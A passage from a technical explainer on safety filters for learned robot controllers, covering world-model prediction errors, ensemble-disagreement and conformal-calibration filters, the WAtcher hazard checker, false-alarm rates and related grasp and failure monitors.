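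The separate encoder probably did best because it was trained only to predict which pushes end in a collision. It had to keep the block's position but could discard anything that only helps with planning. A larger latent state doesn't explain the result, since the encoder's has 20 numbers and the world model's has 192. Having the right information isn't enough either, because a similar classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block rejected 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% with the safety encoder. The encoder seems to have arranged the information in a way that makes unsafe actions easier to tell from safe ones.

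The comparison in the table has several limitations. The safety encoder uses a different type of network and also learned to predict how long the ball would take to brake. Mootz and colleagues tried only one weighting of the labels in joint training and tested only one maze and one world model. If the filters may accept 20% of hazards, all three refuse about 4% of safe actions, so the advantage disappears.

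*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from other simulated tasks, where adapting an image encoder while training the safety filter substantially improved collision avoidance. But this also changes the latent states, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer fits. The separate encoder in the maze is similarly limited because it has no world model of its own, and its classifier produces a verdict directly from the present state and action. This works for a push followed by braking, but a hazard that develops over minutes would need labels that cover those minutes.

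### Choosing sensors and training targets

An engineer first needs to find out whether the sensors record the hazard at all. The information score can give an early indication if the labels come from something that measures the hazard. If people had labelled the simulated vehicle from its colour images, they would have marked an overheated vehicle on the plate as safe, and the colour camera would have appeared to work perfectly. A sensor that is too expensive to put on every robot can still be fitted to one to provide labels and training targets.

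The next check is whether the encoder keeps what the sensors recorded. An engineer can test this directly with pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, checking whether the latent state differs too. Prediction error is a poor substitute. In the cart experiment, *Latent Safety Filters* compared 30 ordinary encoders with 30 that also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This extra requirement cut the typical uncertainty about the cart's distance from the end of the track from about 1.6 m to 6 cm, and the controllers imitated the expert just as well. The better encoders had slightly higher prediction error on average, so choosing by prediction error would have favoured the ordinary ones.

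Detailed training targets may also work better than "safe" or "unsafe" labels. Adding such labels to the world model's training helped little in the maze, and the colour-only wax filter failed even though its encoder was also trained with them. Training the model to reconstruct infrared images or recover the cart's position helped much more. These results come from different tasks and networks, so they are only suggestive, but a measured quantity gives the encoder more information about each recording than a yes-or-no label.

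All these targets require someone to name the hazard in advance. If an encoder is trained only to avoid walls and blocks, nothing in its training teaches it to preserve information about a puddle on the floor, even if the camera shows the puddle clearly.

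## A car on an unexpectedly slippery patch: when the model is wrong

A puddle can also change how a machine moves, and then the world model is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal test this with a simulated car that can steer around an obstacle but can't brake, like the one in the bag-of-sweets experiments. They add a "slippery" patch that raises the car's speed by half. The world model learned from 1,500 drives without the patch, so it still predicts the car's normal speed there.

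The earlier car shows how much this matters. It drove at 1 m/s, turned at up to 1.25 radians per second and had to avoid an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. At 1.5 m/s its turning radius grows from 0.8 m to 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 m. If it is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle, it can now escape only from a distance of

$$d \geq \sqrt{(1.2 + 0.5)^2 - 1.2^2} \approx 1.20 \text{ m}$$

At the old speed, the limit was 1.02 m. At 1.1 m, a filter that assumes the old speed calculates that the car can still miss the obstacle by 6 cm, but even the hardest turn would take it 7 cm inside the obstacle's edge. A real slippery road would probably weaken the steering too, which would move the limit even further out.

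The state estimate is correct here, since the camera shows where the car is and which way it points, but the prediction is wrong. In each 0.05 s step, the model predicts 5 cm of travel and the car covers 7.5 cm. Cao and Bansal compared three signals that a filter might use to detect such an error, and two of them didn't respond in time to prevent a crash.

### Disagreement between predictors

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a filter that looks for situations in which the world model lacks data. It adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks that learn from the same recordings to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, but start with different random weights. The networks converge on the same prediction where there are many recordings, but their predictions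 differ where there are few, because each network extrapolates in its own way.

A prediction can also be uncertain because the outcome is random, and more data wouldn't change that. Each network therefore predicts a spread as well as a mean, and UNISafe measures the disagreement as

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k)$$

Here $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is a form of entropy. The first term is the uncertainty of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks predict one number, each with a standard deviation of 1. If their means are 2 apart, $u$ is about 0.38. If their means are equal, $u$ is 0, even if both standard deviations rise to 10.

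The threshold comes from conformal calibration, the technique that can limit how many unsafe actions a filter accepts, used here to limit false alarms. For the car, Seo and colleagues took 500 ordinary drives and found, for each, the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceeded. They used the 476th lowest of these 500 levels as the threshold. There is then at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in a new ordinary drive will exceed the threshold. The calibration doesn't measure how many unfamiliar situations the threshold will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of those.

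UNISafe adds every transition above the threshold to the failure set and then computes the unsafe set as before, so the backup policy learns to avoid both known failures and situations the model can't predict. If even the backup action leads to high disagreement, the robot can halt and wait for a person.

In one simulated test, no training drive entered the forbidden zone, so the filter had no example of a failure. It still classified states as safe or unsafe with an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 77% for a version that checked only whether the predicted state looked unusual. Checking only the predicted state is unreliable because world models often predict a familiar state when the real situation is unfamiliar. In one drive predicted by the model, the car entered a zone missing from the data and then jumped to a safe position.

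In the main test on a real robot, an arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top without knocking the tower over. The 720 training recordings included only 90 failures, far fewer than the ways a tower can fall. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of commands that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the original latent filter, even though they had raised that filter's threshold to make it more cautious.

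A replay doesn't adapt when the filter interferes, so it can't show whether a robot would still finish its work. A simulated task gives some idea of that. In it, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one.

| How the task policy learned | Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From rewards | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
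| From rewards | Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| From rewards | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| From demonstrations | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| From demonstrations | Original latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| From demonstrations | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures and the most successes with both policies. But with the second policy, more than a quarter of the runs ended with the task unfinished.

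### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

On the slippery patch, the networks agreed with one another until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal mapped the networks' disagreement across the car's positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the floor.

This is expected, because the car's position, heading and steering were all ordinary, and every network had learned from the same drives how far a car moves in one step. Disagreement between the networks reveals a shortage of data, but here they had plenty, all collected on a floor without the patch. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes no unknown disturbances while the robot is running.

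The models in an ensemble can also start to agree again after their predictions have gone wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues studied this in *Biased Dreams* (2026), using recurrent state-space models, the type of world model UNISafe uses. They had the models predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

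The position error grew throughout the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states, but the networks' disagreement did not. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar ones. According to Berger and colleagues, the rollouts drift back towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well, where the networks' predictions agree even though the real body is somewhere else by then. The evidence for the drift is a set of two-dimensional plots, which they describe as observations rather than definitive findings.

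UNISafe partly protects against this. The safety Bellman equation scores a rollout by its worst moment, so a single early step with disagreement above the threshold counts as a failure even if the networks agree afterwards. This doesn't catch a rollout whose disagreement starts just below the threshold and then falls while the error grows.

### Errors in the safety value

A filter can also check its past estimates. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a method for this called ACoFi. Before each action, the filter estimates the action's safety value. When the next image arrives, it recalculates the value from the state that followed. If the estimate was 0.40 and the new figure is 0.25, the error is 0.15. If the new figure is higher than the estimate, the error counts as zero, because underestimating safety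 doesn't endanger anyone. As errors accumulate, ACoFi raises the safety value an action needs to pass.

Huriot and colleagues tested the ACoFi filter on a simulated car whose steering varied at random, by up to the full strength of a normal turn. The safety value was too low in an average of 4.8 of about 600 steps with a fixed threshold, and in 1.7 with ACoFi. In a harder driving simulation, ACoFi reduced the average from 140 of 1,000 steps to between 20 and 54, depending on the setting. The car reached about one goal per run with either filter, and six without a filter.

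All these figures count low values of the learned value function, not collisions, so they leave out any danger that the value function misses. ACoFi's guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, has the same limitation. It limits the long-run share of steps in which the safety value falls below the predicted bound, and the car tests set that limit at 20%.

On Cao and Bansal's slippery patch, ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, and the threshold didn't rise. The value function had been learned inside the faulty world model, so both values ACoFi compared came from the same faulty source. Even so, for a car 1.5 m from the obstacle's centre and driving straight at it, an exact value function for the old speed would have given a value after one step about 2 cm lower than the estimate. The learned function was apparently too inaccurate to show so small a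 difference.

### Measuring the prediction error directly

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the predicted latent state $\hat{z}_t$ with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the next image. The distance between them is the prediction error:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

This error rose sharply when the car entered the patch. The filter sets a radius that should cover most errors, such as the 80th percentile of those recorded so far. It then searches all latent states within that radius of the next predicted state for the one with the lowest safety value. If that value is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over. The filter is pessimistic because it judges an action by the worst state that recent errors make plausible. While the predictions are good, the radius stays small and the filter behaves much like the original one.

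The percentile changes as the car drives. Adaptive conformal inference, which ACoFi also uses, updates it after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't. The target share of misses is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. In the experiments with robot arms, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.20, so the radius is the 80th percentile. A miss changes $\alpha_t$ by 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.04, which raises the radius to the 84th percentile. Each step without a miss adds 0.01 to $\alpha_t$, so four of them cancel one miss, and misses settle at about one step in five. The radius also grows because the filter takes the percentile from a record that now includes the new, larger errors.

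On the patch, the wider search lowered the safety value early enough for the backup policy to steer the car past the obstacle. The method doesn't guarantee this, because the radius covers the error of only one prediction, while the value function still assumes the old speed for the rest of the turn. In the worked example, the model is wrong by 2.5 cm per step. If latent distances matched distances on the floor, a radius of 2.5 cm would make the filter turn the car about 2.5 cm earlier, but it would have to turn 18 cm earlier. Latent distances don't convert into centimetres this way, and in Cao and Bansal's run the radius happened to be large enough.

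### What the coverage guarantee promises

Adaptive conformal inference keeps the share of misses near its target whatever causes the errors. It can do so because it makes the radius infinite when there have been too many misses. A filter with an infinite radius would always find some dangerous state and block everything, so Cao and Bansal limit the radius to a maximum taken from calibration runs. They prove that, with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}}$,

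$$\text{share of misses} \leq \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the run, and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ are tolerances used to set the maximum radius. Both tolerances were 0.25 in the experiments with a real arm. The arm took 15 steps per second, so a ten-second run has 150 steps and the bound is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.85/7.5 ≈ 0.56. This guarantees a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56% of the steps.

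This guarantee is weak. It covers prediction errors rather than accidents, and all of the misses could fall in the half-second before a collision. Using the maximum radius also assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A slippery patch that appears in none of those runs violates this assumption. As Cao and Bansal point out, the filter's own interventions can also violate it if the calibration runs contain no recovery movements. The filter's performance in tests is a better reason to use it than the guarantee.

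### A globe, a vase and a tomato

In the first of these tests, a simulated arm had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under familiar conditions, the pessimistic filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the other filters. Cao and Bansal then made the world model wrong on purpose. In some runs, its predictions covered twice or half the intended time, and in others, it received camera images up to four steps old.

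UNISafe had the fewest failures under these changes, but the arm often stalled. The predictions of UNISafe's networks disagreed so frequently that the backup policy kept taking over. Cao and Bansal suspect that the many kinds of contact in this task make disagreement more likely than in the car simulation. The pessimistic filter had the most successes and far fewer failures than ACoFi and the original latent filter.

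The pessimistic filter also left more tasks unfinished. After the filter pulled the arm back, the task policy had to continue from a position its training hadn't prepared it for. Cao and Bansal argue that this is less serious than a failure, because the robot can retry an unfinished task but can't undo breaking a vase. Their argument is convincing for an arm at a shelf, but less so for a vehicle that stalls in traffic, as Cruise's taxis did.

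The second test used a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A throw failed if the tomato landed anywhere else. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many throws that would otherwise have failed. In the second condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. The original latent filter and ACoFi prevented few of these failures, while UNISafe and the pessimistic filter prevented many. UNISafe did well because such a violent movement was unlike the training data and the networks' predictions for it diverged.

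In the third condition, the camera images were ten steps, or two thirds of a second, old. The pessimistic filter still rescued many throws, twice as many as the next best filter. Old images look normal, so the predictions of UNISafe's networks continued to agree in the run that Cao and Bansal examined closely. The prediction error stayed high throughout that run because the arm's movements no longer matched the images.

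In the same run, the error also spiked while the tomato was bouncing harmlessly in the pan. A large error means only that the model was wrong, so a filter that reacts to every surprise will refuse some safe actions. But a change in something the encoder discards, such as the cart's position in the cart-and-pole example, produces no error.

The pessimistic filter needed about 40 ms per step on a fast graphics card because it searches for the worst state. The others needed 17–18 ms. At 15 steps per second, each step can take up to 67 ms.

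### Applying an observed error to other actions

Cao and Bansal use only the size of the error, so their filter searches equally far in every direction. The error's direction is also informative, because on the patch the car always ends up further forward than predicted. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun use the whole error to work out what would have happened if the machine had acted differently.

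Their example is a boat in a hidden current. Suppose the boat heads north and the world model predicts that it will travel 10 m north. It arrives 3 m east of that point. The model also predicts that a boat heading east would travel 10 m east. If the current would have pushed that boat in the same way, it would have ended up 13 m to the east. In general, the rule is

$$\hat{y}(b) = y + \big[m(b) - m(a)\big]$$

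The observed outcome $y$ includes the effect of the disturbance. The model's predictions for the action taken, $m(a)$, and the alternative, $m(b)$, give how much changing the action would change the outcome. The rule needs no further training.

It needs an assumption, because ordinary recordings, however many there are, can't show that the current would have pushed the boat the same way on the other heading. Each recording contains one action under one disturbance. Suppose boats drift left half the time and right half the time, whichever way they head. Each current might push a boat to the same side on both headings or to opposite sides, and the recordings would look identical. Balestriero and colleagues prove that even a perfect predictor can't tell such cases apart.

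They therefore assume that the disturbance adds a force of its own, as a current or a gust of wind does. The action and the disturbance then affect each other only by gradually changing the boat's position and speed, which matters little over a short step. Under some further conditions, halving the step reduces the share of the disturbance's effect that the rule doesn't account for to about a quarter of its previous value.

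In four simulated tasks, world models using the rule explained 86–96% of the variation in what would have happened under other actions, compared with 38–46% without it. Another test asked which action would have reached a goal under the disturbance that had just occurred. The rule found such an action in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but didn't know the outcome. In this test, seeing what happened once helped more than having perfect equations.

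The rule works on the simulated slippery patch, at least for one step, because the patch adds about 2.5 cm of forward travel whether the car steers or not. Real ice is different, and the paper lists "braking on ice" among the cases where the rule fails. Suppose ice reduces the effect of the brakes to a fifth of normal. A driver who brakes gently, expecting to slow by 1 m/s, slows by only 0.2 m/s. The rule then subtracts the same 0.8 m/s shortfall from hard braking, predicting that braking that would normally slow the car by 5 m/s will slow it by 4.2 m/s. It would actually slow the car by 1 m/s. Because ice reduces braking by a proportion and not a fixed amount, the rule's error grows with how hard the car brakes.

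For a simulated robot hand with a similar fault, the rule explained at most 11% of the variation, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected model, so ignoring the observed error worked better than reusing it. Collisions also caused problems, because a small change in the action can determine whether two objects touch.

Reusing an error for the next action also requires the disturbance to last. When one fault persisted over three steps, the correction raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%. When a new disturbance arose at every step, the correction made little difference. When there was no disturbance, it lowered success by 4–15 percentage points, because the error in one step didn't help predict the error in the next. *Counterfactual World Models* reports only simulations and doesn't test a safety filter. But a filter could use the rule to centre its search on where the car is likely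 to be, and might then need a smaller radius.

### When the first error is the accident

A machine can measure its prediction error only after it has moved. Suppose the slippery patch surrounds the obstacle and begins 1.25 m from its centre. The car drives onto the patch, and one step later the camera shows that it has moved farther than predicted. By then the car is 1.175 m from the centre, closer than the 1.20 m it needs, so no filter can keep it safe. If the patch began at 1.35 m, the car would detect the error at 1.275 m, and an immediate turn would still work.

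Some hazards leave no time between the first prediction error and the harm. When the Mars rover Spirit broke through the crust at a site called Troy, the ground could have behaved as predicted until the moment it gave way. If so, a filter based on prediction error would have had nothing to react to. Disagreement between predictors can be measured before the robot acts, so it can be used to stop the robot from trying something unfamiliar. But it wouldn't help with a familiar movement on ground that looks familiar.

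For such hazards, engineers must build in a safety margin beforehand. A filter that always assumed a speed of 1.5 m/s would turn the car at 1.20 m and keep it safe on the patch. But it would also block every safe approach between 1.02 m and 1.20 m on dry ground, and engineers would still have to decide in advance how slippery the floor could get.

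## A robot policy that imagines each movement before making it

The latent safety filters for the bag, the hot plate and the slippery patch all needed a world model trained for the purpose. Some newer robot policies already contain a network that generates video of the near future to help them choose movements. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network to check each movement before the robot makes it. In simulation, this check cut the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the robot finished its tasks about as often as before.

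### From camera images to movements

Many general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to movements. Engineers usually start from a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a policy can move a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned from the web what she looks like. It can't untie a shoelace unless its robot recordings show that skill, because still pictures show what things are but little about how they move.

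A world-action model typically starts from a network trained to generate video. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the difference as two formulas. A direct policy gives the probability of a sequence of movements $a$, given the current images $o$ and the instruction $l$:

$$p(a \mid o, l)$$

Many world-action models put a future video $v$ in between:

$$p(a \mid o, l) = \int p(v \mid o, l)\; p(a \mid o, l, v)\, dv$$

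The first factor generates a future that fits the instruction, and the second predicts the movements that would produce it. Some designs use two networks in turn, while others generate the video and the movements together. Either way, the video part can learn from recordings that contain no robot commands, such as the first-person videos of everyday life mentioned in The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*. Ye and colleagues' model, DreamZero, made more than twice as much progress on new tasks and in new places as leading vision-language-action models.

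Generating video takes time, so Yuan and colleagues trained a policy to predict video but had it skip the prediction when the robot is running. On a simulated benchmark it succeeded in 91.8% of trials, while two versions that did generate the future succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3%. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on tasks and scenes that the training data didn't include. The policy succeeded in 96.7% of simulated trials and 80.0% of real ones when it generated the future, but in only 9.2% and 13.3% when it didn't. Skipping this step therefore seems to have little effect on success only when conditions are familiar.

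A generated video is not yet a safety check, however, because the first factor in the formula doesn't contain the movements. The video shows what should happen if the task goes well. The policy might generate a video of a clean grasp of a cup and then output commands that knock the cup over. A world model, by contrast, has to predict what those particular commands would do.

### How WAtcher checks a movement

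Shan and colleagues get an answer to that question from the policy's own video network. During training, information flows both ways between this network and the one that generates movements. The video network can therefore also take a finished sequence of movements as given and generate its outcome. Before each movement, WAtcher goes through four steps:

1. The policy proposes 16 commands, which cover about a second of motion.
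2. The video network holds these commands fixed and generates one small picture per camera of the scene afterwards.
3. Safe-Guard, a separate network, computes a risk score from the current images, the robot's state, the 16 commands and the generated pictures.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the robot carries out the commands. Otherwise it retreats a short way, takes new images and lets the policy propose again. In simulation, three refusals in a row stop the robot.

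A video network of this kind starts from random noise and removes it in steps, a process called denoising. Yuan and colleagues' models use ten steps, but WAtcher uses two, and its pictures are only 160 × 192 pixels. The policy takes 92 ms per decision, and Safe-Guard adds 32 ms.

Safe-Guard gives each command $k$ its own score $r_k$, gives the whole sequence another score $r_{\text{all}}$, and takes the highest:

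$$\rho = \max\left(\max_k r_k,\; r_{\text{all}}\right)$$

If 15 commands score 0.05 and one scores 0.90, the average is about 0.10, but the robot retreats because the maximum is 0.90. The score for the whole sequence is meant to detect hazards that no single command reveals, such as an object that slips a little further with each command. Without that score, Safe-Guard detected 91.7% of hazards on one test, down from 94.3%.

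Safe-Guard estimates whether harm will occur during the movement or very soon after it. Unlike a latent safety filter, it doesn't compute the unsafe set, so a movement that leaves a plate badly balanced could pass, even if the plate falls three seconds later.

### Hazards made on purpose

Demonstrations for training robots rarely show collisions or dropped objects, so Shan and colleagues had to produce examples themselves. Their software starts from a saved moment in an expert's motion and alters the motion that follows. It may shift the movement, speed it up or delay one arm. Other changes are meant to cause a particular accident, for example by lowering the gripper into the table or opening it slightly while it carries something.

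The software then executes the disturbed movement and records contacts, object heights and the time of each event. Only these events determine the label, so a disturbed movement that touches nothing counts as safe, as does one that merely fails at its task. The hazards include collisions, drops, slips and a few semantic hazards, such as a knife moving towards a hand.

The resulting dataset has 25,434 labelled windows, each a short stretch of motion, and 7,392 of them are hazardous. Most of the labelling didn't require people. A language model reviewed ambiguous simulated cases, and the researchers removed those it couldn't settle. People checked the labels from the real robot. In a blind audit of 300 random windows, two annotators agreed with 95.7% of the labels. Removing the unclear cases probably made the dataset somewhat easier than the situations a robot encounters at work.

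### Fewer hazards, and how much the pictures contribute

Shan and colleagues ran the policy 400 times on four simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and hanging up a mug. Safe-Guard had been trained on these tasks, but not in these scenes. They also adapted Safe-Guard with 258 windows from a real robot arm, then staged three kinds of accident with that arm in 60 runs.

| | Simulated trials with a hazard | Real runs with a hazard |
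|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 27.0% | 43 of 60 |
| Safe-Guard without generated pictures | 16.8% | 13 of 60 |
| Safe-Guard with generated pictures | 10.8% | 6 of 60 |

The middle row suggests that most of the improvement came from the judging step. A scorer trained on real hazards, without generated pictures of the future, accounted for about 60% of the reduction in simulation and 30 of the 37 hazards prevented on the real arm. The pictures contributed the rest, which is still substantial.

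The generated pictures helped most with failures that are hard to predict from the commands alone. On recorded data, they raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for drops and slips, but by only 2.6 points for unwanted contacts. A collision can often be predicted from where the commands send the arm, but a slip is visible only in the outcome. The pictures also had to show the disturbed movement being tested. The overall gain shrank from 4.8 points to 1.1 when the video network instead generated the result of the policy's own plan.

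An ordinary collision check, by contrast, was better at preventing unwanted contacts than drops and slips. Given the exact geometry of the simulated scene, it reduced the number of trials with unwanted contacts from 52 to 11. It reduced those with drops and slips only from 56 to 49, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 25. Running both would make sense, although Shan and colleagues don't report a test of the combination.

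Any filter that often stops the robot will prevent some accidents by chance. To account for this, the researchers also blocked movements at random, as often as Safe-Guard did. In a smaller test with randomised scenes, random blocking lowered the share of hazardous trials only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard lowered it to 10.0%. Task success in that test rose slightly, from 78.8% to 82.5%. On the real arm's normal tasks, it fell from 75.5% to 74.0%, a difference of three runs in 200.

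Even a perfect detector, which refused every hazardous movement and no others, left hazards in 3.8% of the randomised trials. In some of these trials, the robot may already have been in the unsafe set.

### Same scene, different movement

Shan and colleagues wrote a 300-question test to compare Safe-Guard with general-purpose AI models. Each question includes the camera images, the robot's state and a proposed movement, and the task is to predict whether the movement would cause a hazard. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe movements accepted, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

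Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, GPT-6 Astra 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%. The two general models had no training on the task and received the movement as a list of numbers, without generated pictures or examples. With richer inputs and one example of each kind of hazard, the best of ten such models reached 81.0%. A much smaller vision-language model reached 91.1% after the researchers trained it on their hazard data and gave it the generated pictures. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from training and inputs.

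The test includes 101 pairs of questions that share a scene and differ only in the movement. The pairs in the ball-and-block maze did the opposite, keeping the push the same and moving the block. If one movement in a pair is hazardous and the other is safe, a detector that reacts only to the scene must get one wrong. In one microphone example, which the researchers chose to show such failures, three of the general models flagged both movements. On questions about a knife near a hand, the models tended to react to the knife and ignore where the hand was.

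Safe-Guard depends on the movement. When the researchers swapped in a movement from another window, its balanced accuracy fell by 36.8 points, to little better than guessing. Swapping the generated pictures lowered balanced accuracy by 10.9 points.

### When nine in ten alarms are false

Shan and colleagues also tested Safe-Guard on 1,352 new windows, where its balanced accuracy was 92.1%. About nine in ten alarms were correct, partly because hazards made up 45% of those windows. A robot at work should meet far fewer hazards, so a smaller share of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

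Suppose that 1% of proposed movements are hazardous and that Safe-Guard is right 92.1% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 movements, 100 are hazardous and it catches 92 of them. It also raises an alarm for 7.9% of the 9,900 safe movements, which is 782. The share of false alarms is

$$\frac{782}{782 + 92} \approx 89\%$$

The same detector gives very different alarms depending on how common hazards are:

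| Hazardous movements | False alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|
| 45% | 9% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

A better policy proposes fewer hazardous movements, so a larger share of Safe-Guard's alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of proposed movements are hazardous, Safe-Guard would have to refuse no more than 0.9% of safe movements while catching the same share of hazards as before.

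The check is useful despite its false alarms because a needless retreat does so little harm here. After an alarm, the chance of a real hazard is about 11%, up from 1%. A retreat is therefore worthwhile if the hazard is roughly ten times as bad as a needless retreat, and a broken bowl easily is. The result would be different if every alarm required someone to come over or stopped a production line.

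The 92.1% figure is also only an estimate of how Safe-Guard performs on a running robot. When the researchers replayed the movements that the policy had proposed in simulation, they found that Safe-Guard had caught 82.0% of the hazardous ones and refused 5.3% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 1% of movements were hazardous, 86% of alarms would be false. In 60 runs of the real arm without obstacles, Safe-Guard raised three false alarms.

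Safe-Guard was less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, with a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on four tasks absent from its training data. It still reduced hazardous trials on those tasks from 29.8% to 17.3%. But if it were equally accurate on safe and hazardous movements, and only 1% of movements were hazardous, 97% of its alarms would be false.

### A check that shares the policy's model

Safe-Guard scores pictures from the same video network that helps the policy choose its movements, so Safe-Guard and the policy can make the same error, such as missing a glass. But Safe-Guard also receives the real camera images, so it still has some chance of detecting the glass.

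*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) avoids this overlap by using a separate latent world model. Its monitor treats the policy as a black box, using only the camera images and the planned movements. Half a second before the gripper would close, the monitor predicts the latent state half a second after closing. A simple classifier, trained on roughly 250 labelled attempts per task, then estimates whether the grasp will fail. The whole check takes about 22 ms.

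In tests on a real robot, Zheng and colleagues had the arm pause for five seconds after each alarm and then continue, to see whether the alarm was false. ContactGuard detected 22 of 25 failed grasps of a cup and wrongly flagged 2 of 25 good ones. With a box, it detected every failure but also flagged a quarter of the good grasps. With a towel, it missed 6 of 25 failures. When they replaced the plan of a successful grasp with one from a failed attempt, the predicted risk rose in 64–94% of cases, depending on the task. ContactGuard covers only grasps, and it can stop a bad one but cannot then finish the task.

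Sharing the world model apparently does little harm to Safe-Guard's accuracy. When Shan and colleagues gave it pictures from a separately trained world model of the same design, its balanced accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. They also built their own version of ContactGuard and trained it on their hazard data. Safe-Guard detected 92.5% of hazards in the test windows and 82.0% in the policy's replayed proposals, while the ContactGuard version detected 86.1% and 69.9%. If shared errors were the main reason for the drop, it should have been smaller for the ContactGuard version, which has its own world model.

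These averages can't rule out that the video network always misses some rare object, and independence matters most in that case. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends letting a world model inform the safety check but enforcing limits separately from the model. A collision check that uses its own depth camera would be one way to do this.

### Reading the policy instead of predicting the outcome

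A monitor can also detect failures without predicting what will happen next. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads the last internal layer of a vision-language-action model and estimates whether the robot is failing. This works because the layer's values look similar in failing runs of quite different tasks. On simulated tasks it hadn't trained on, the network gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time. The check takes less than a millisecond, so it can run at every step.

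Conformal calibration limits its false alarms to a chosen share of successful runs, for instance 5%. This limit per run is more useful than a limit per movement. With a false-alarm rate of 7.9% per movement, about four in five safe runs of 20 movements would include at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

SAFE needs access to the policy's internals and depends on the information they contain. In two examples from the real robot, it raised the alarm only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, so the alarm could summon help but not prevent the slip. On ContactGuard's four grasping tasks, where both methods had to decide before contact, SAFE was worse than ContactGuard at separating failures from successes on all four.

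Prediction can also help once a movement is under way. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for world-action models. Like the prediction-error filter on the slippery patch, it compares what was predicted, in this case video the model generated earlier, with what the cameras now show. Each check takes 15 ms because it reuses the stored video. If the rest of the plan no longer seems reliable, the policy makes a new one. In randomised simulations, this raised the success rate from 85.7% to 88.2%, and the policy had to plan 69% fewer times.

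### A language model that judges the outcomes

All these monitors learn in advance what counts as a failure, which causes problems when the instruction changes. FOREWARN, presented in *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), uses a vision-language model to make that judgement instead. The policy supplies six different plans, and a latent world model predicts the outcome of each. The vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, for example that the robot grasps the cup by its handle, and then picks the plan that best fits the instruction. FOREWARN is therefore more a planner than a filter, and it can't help if all six plans are bad.

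Wu and colleagues tested FOREWARN on a real arm that had to pick up a cup, pick up a bag of crisps and put a fork in a bowl. The policy alone succeeded in 10–30% of trials, and FOREWARN raised this to 70–80%. A plain classifier given the same predictions did equally well. The researchers then told the robot that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so it should grasp the rim. FOREWARN still succeeded in 80% of trials, while the classifier, which had learned to select the handle, succeeded in none.

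The vision-language model described the outcome correctly 82% of the time with the world model's predictions, compared with 37% when it had only the current images and the planned commands.

This flexibility takes time. The figures below come from different computers, so only the large differences mean much.

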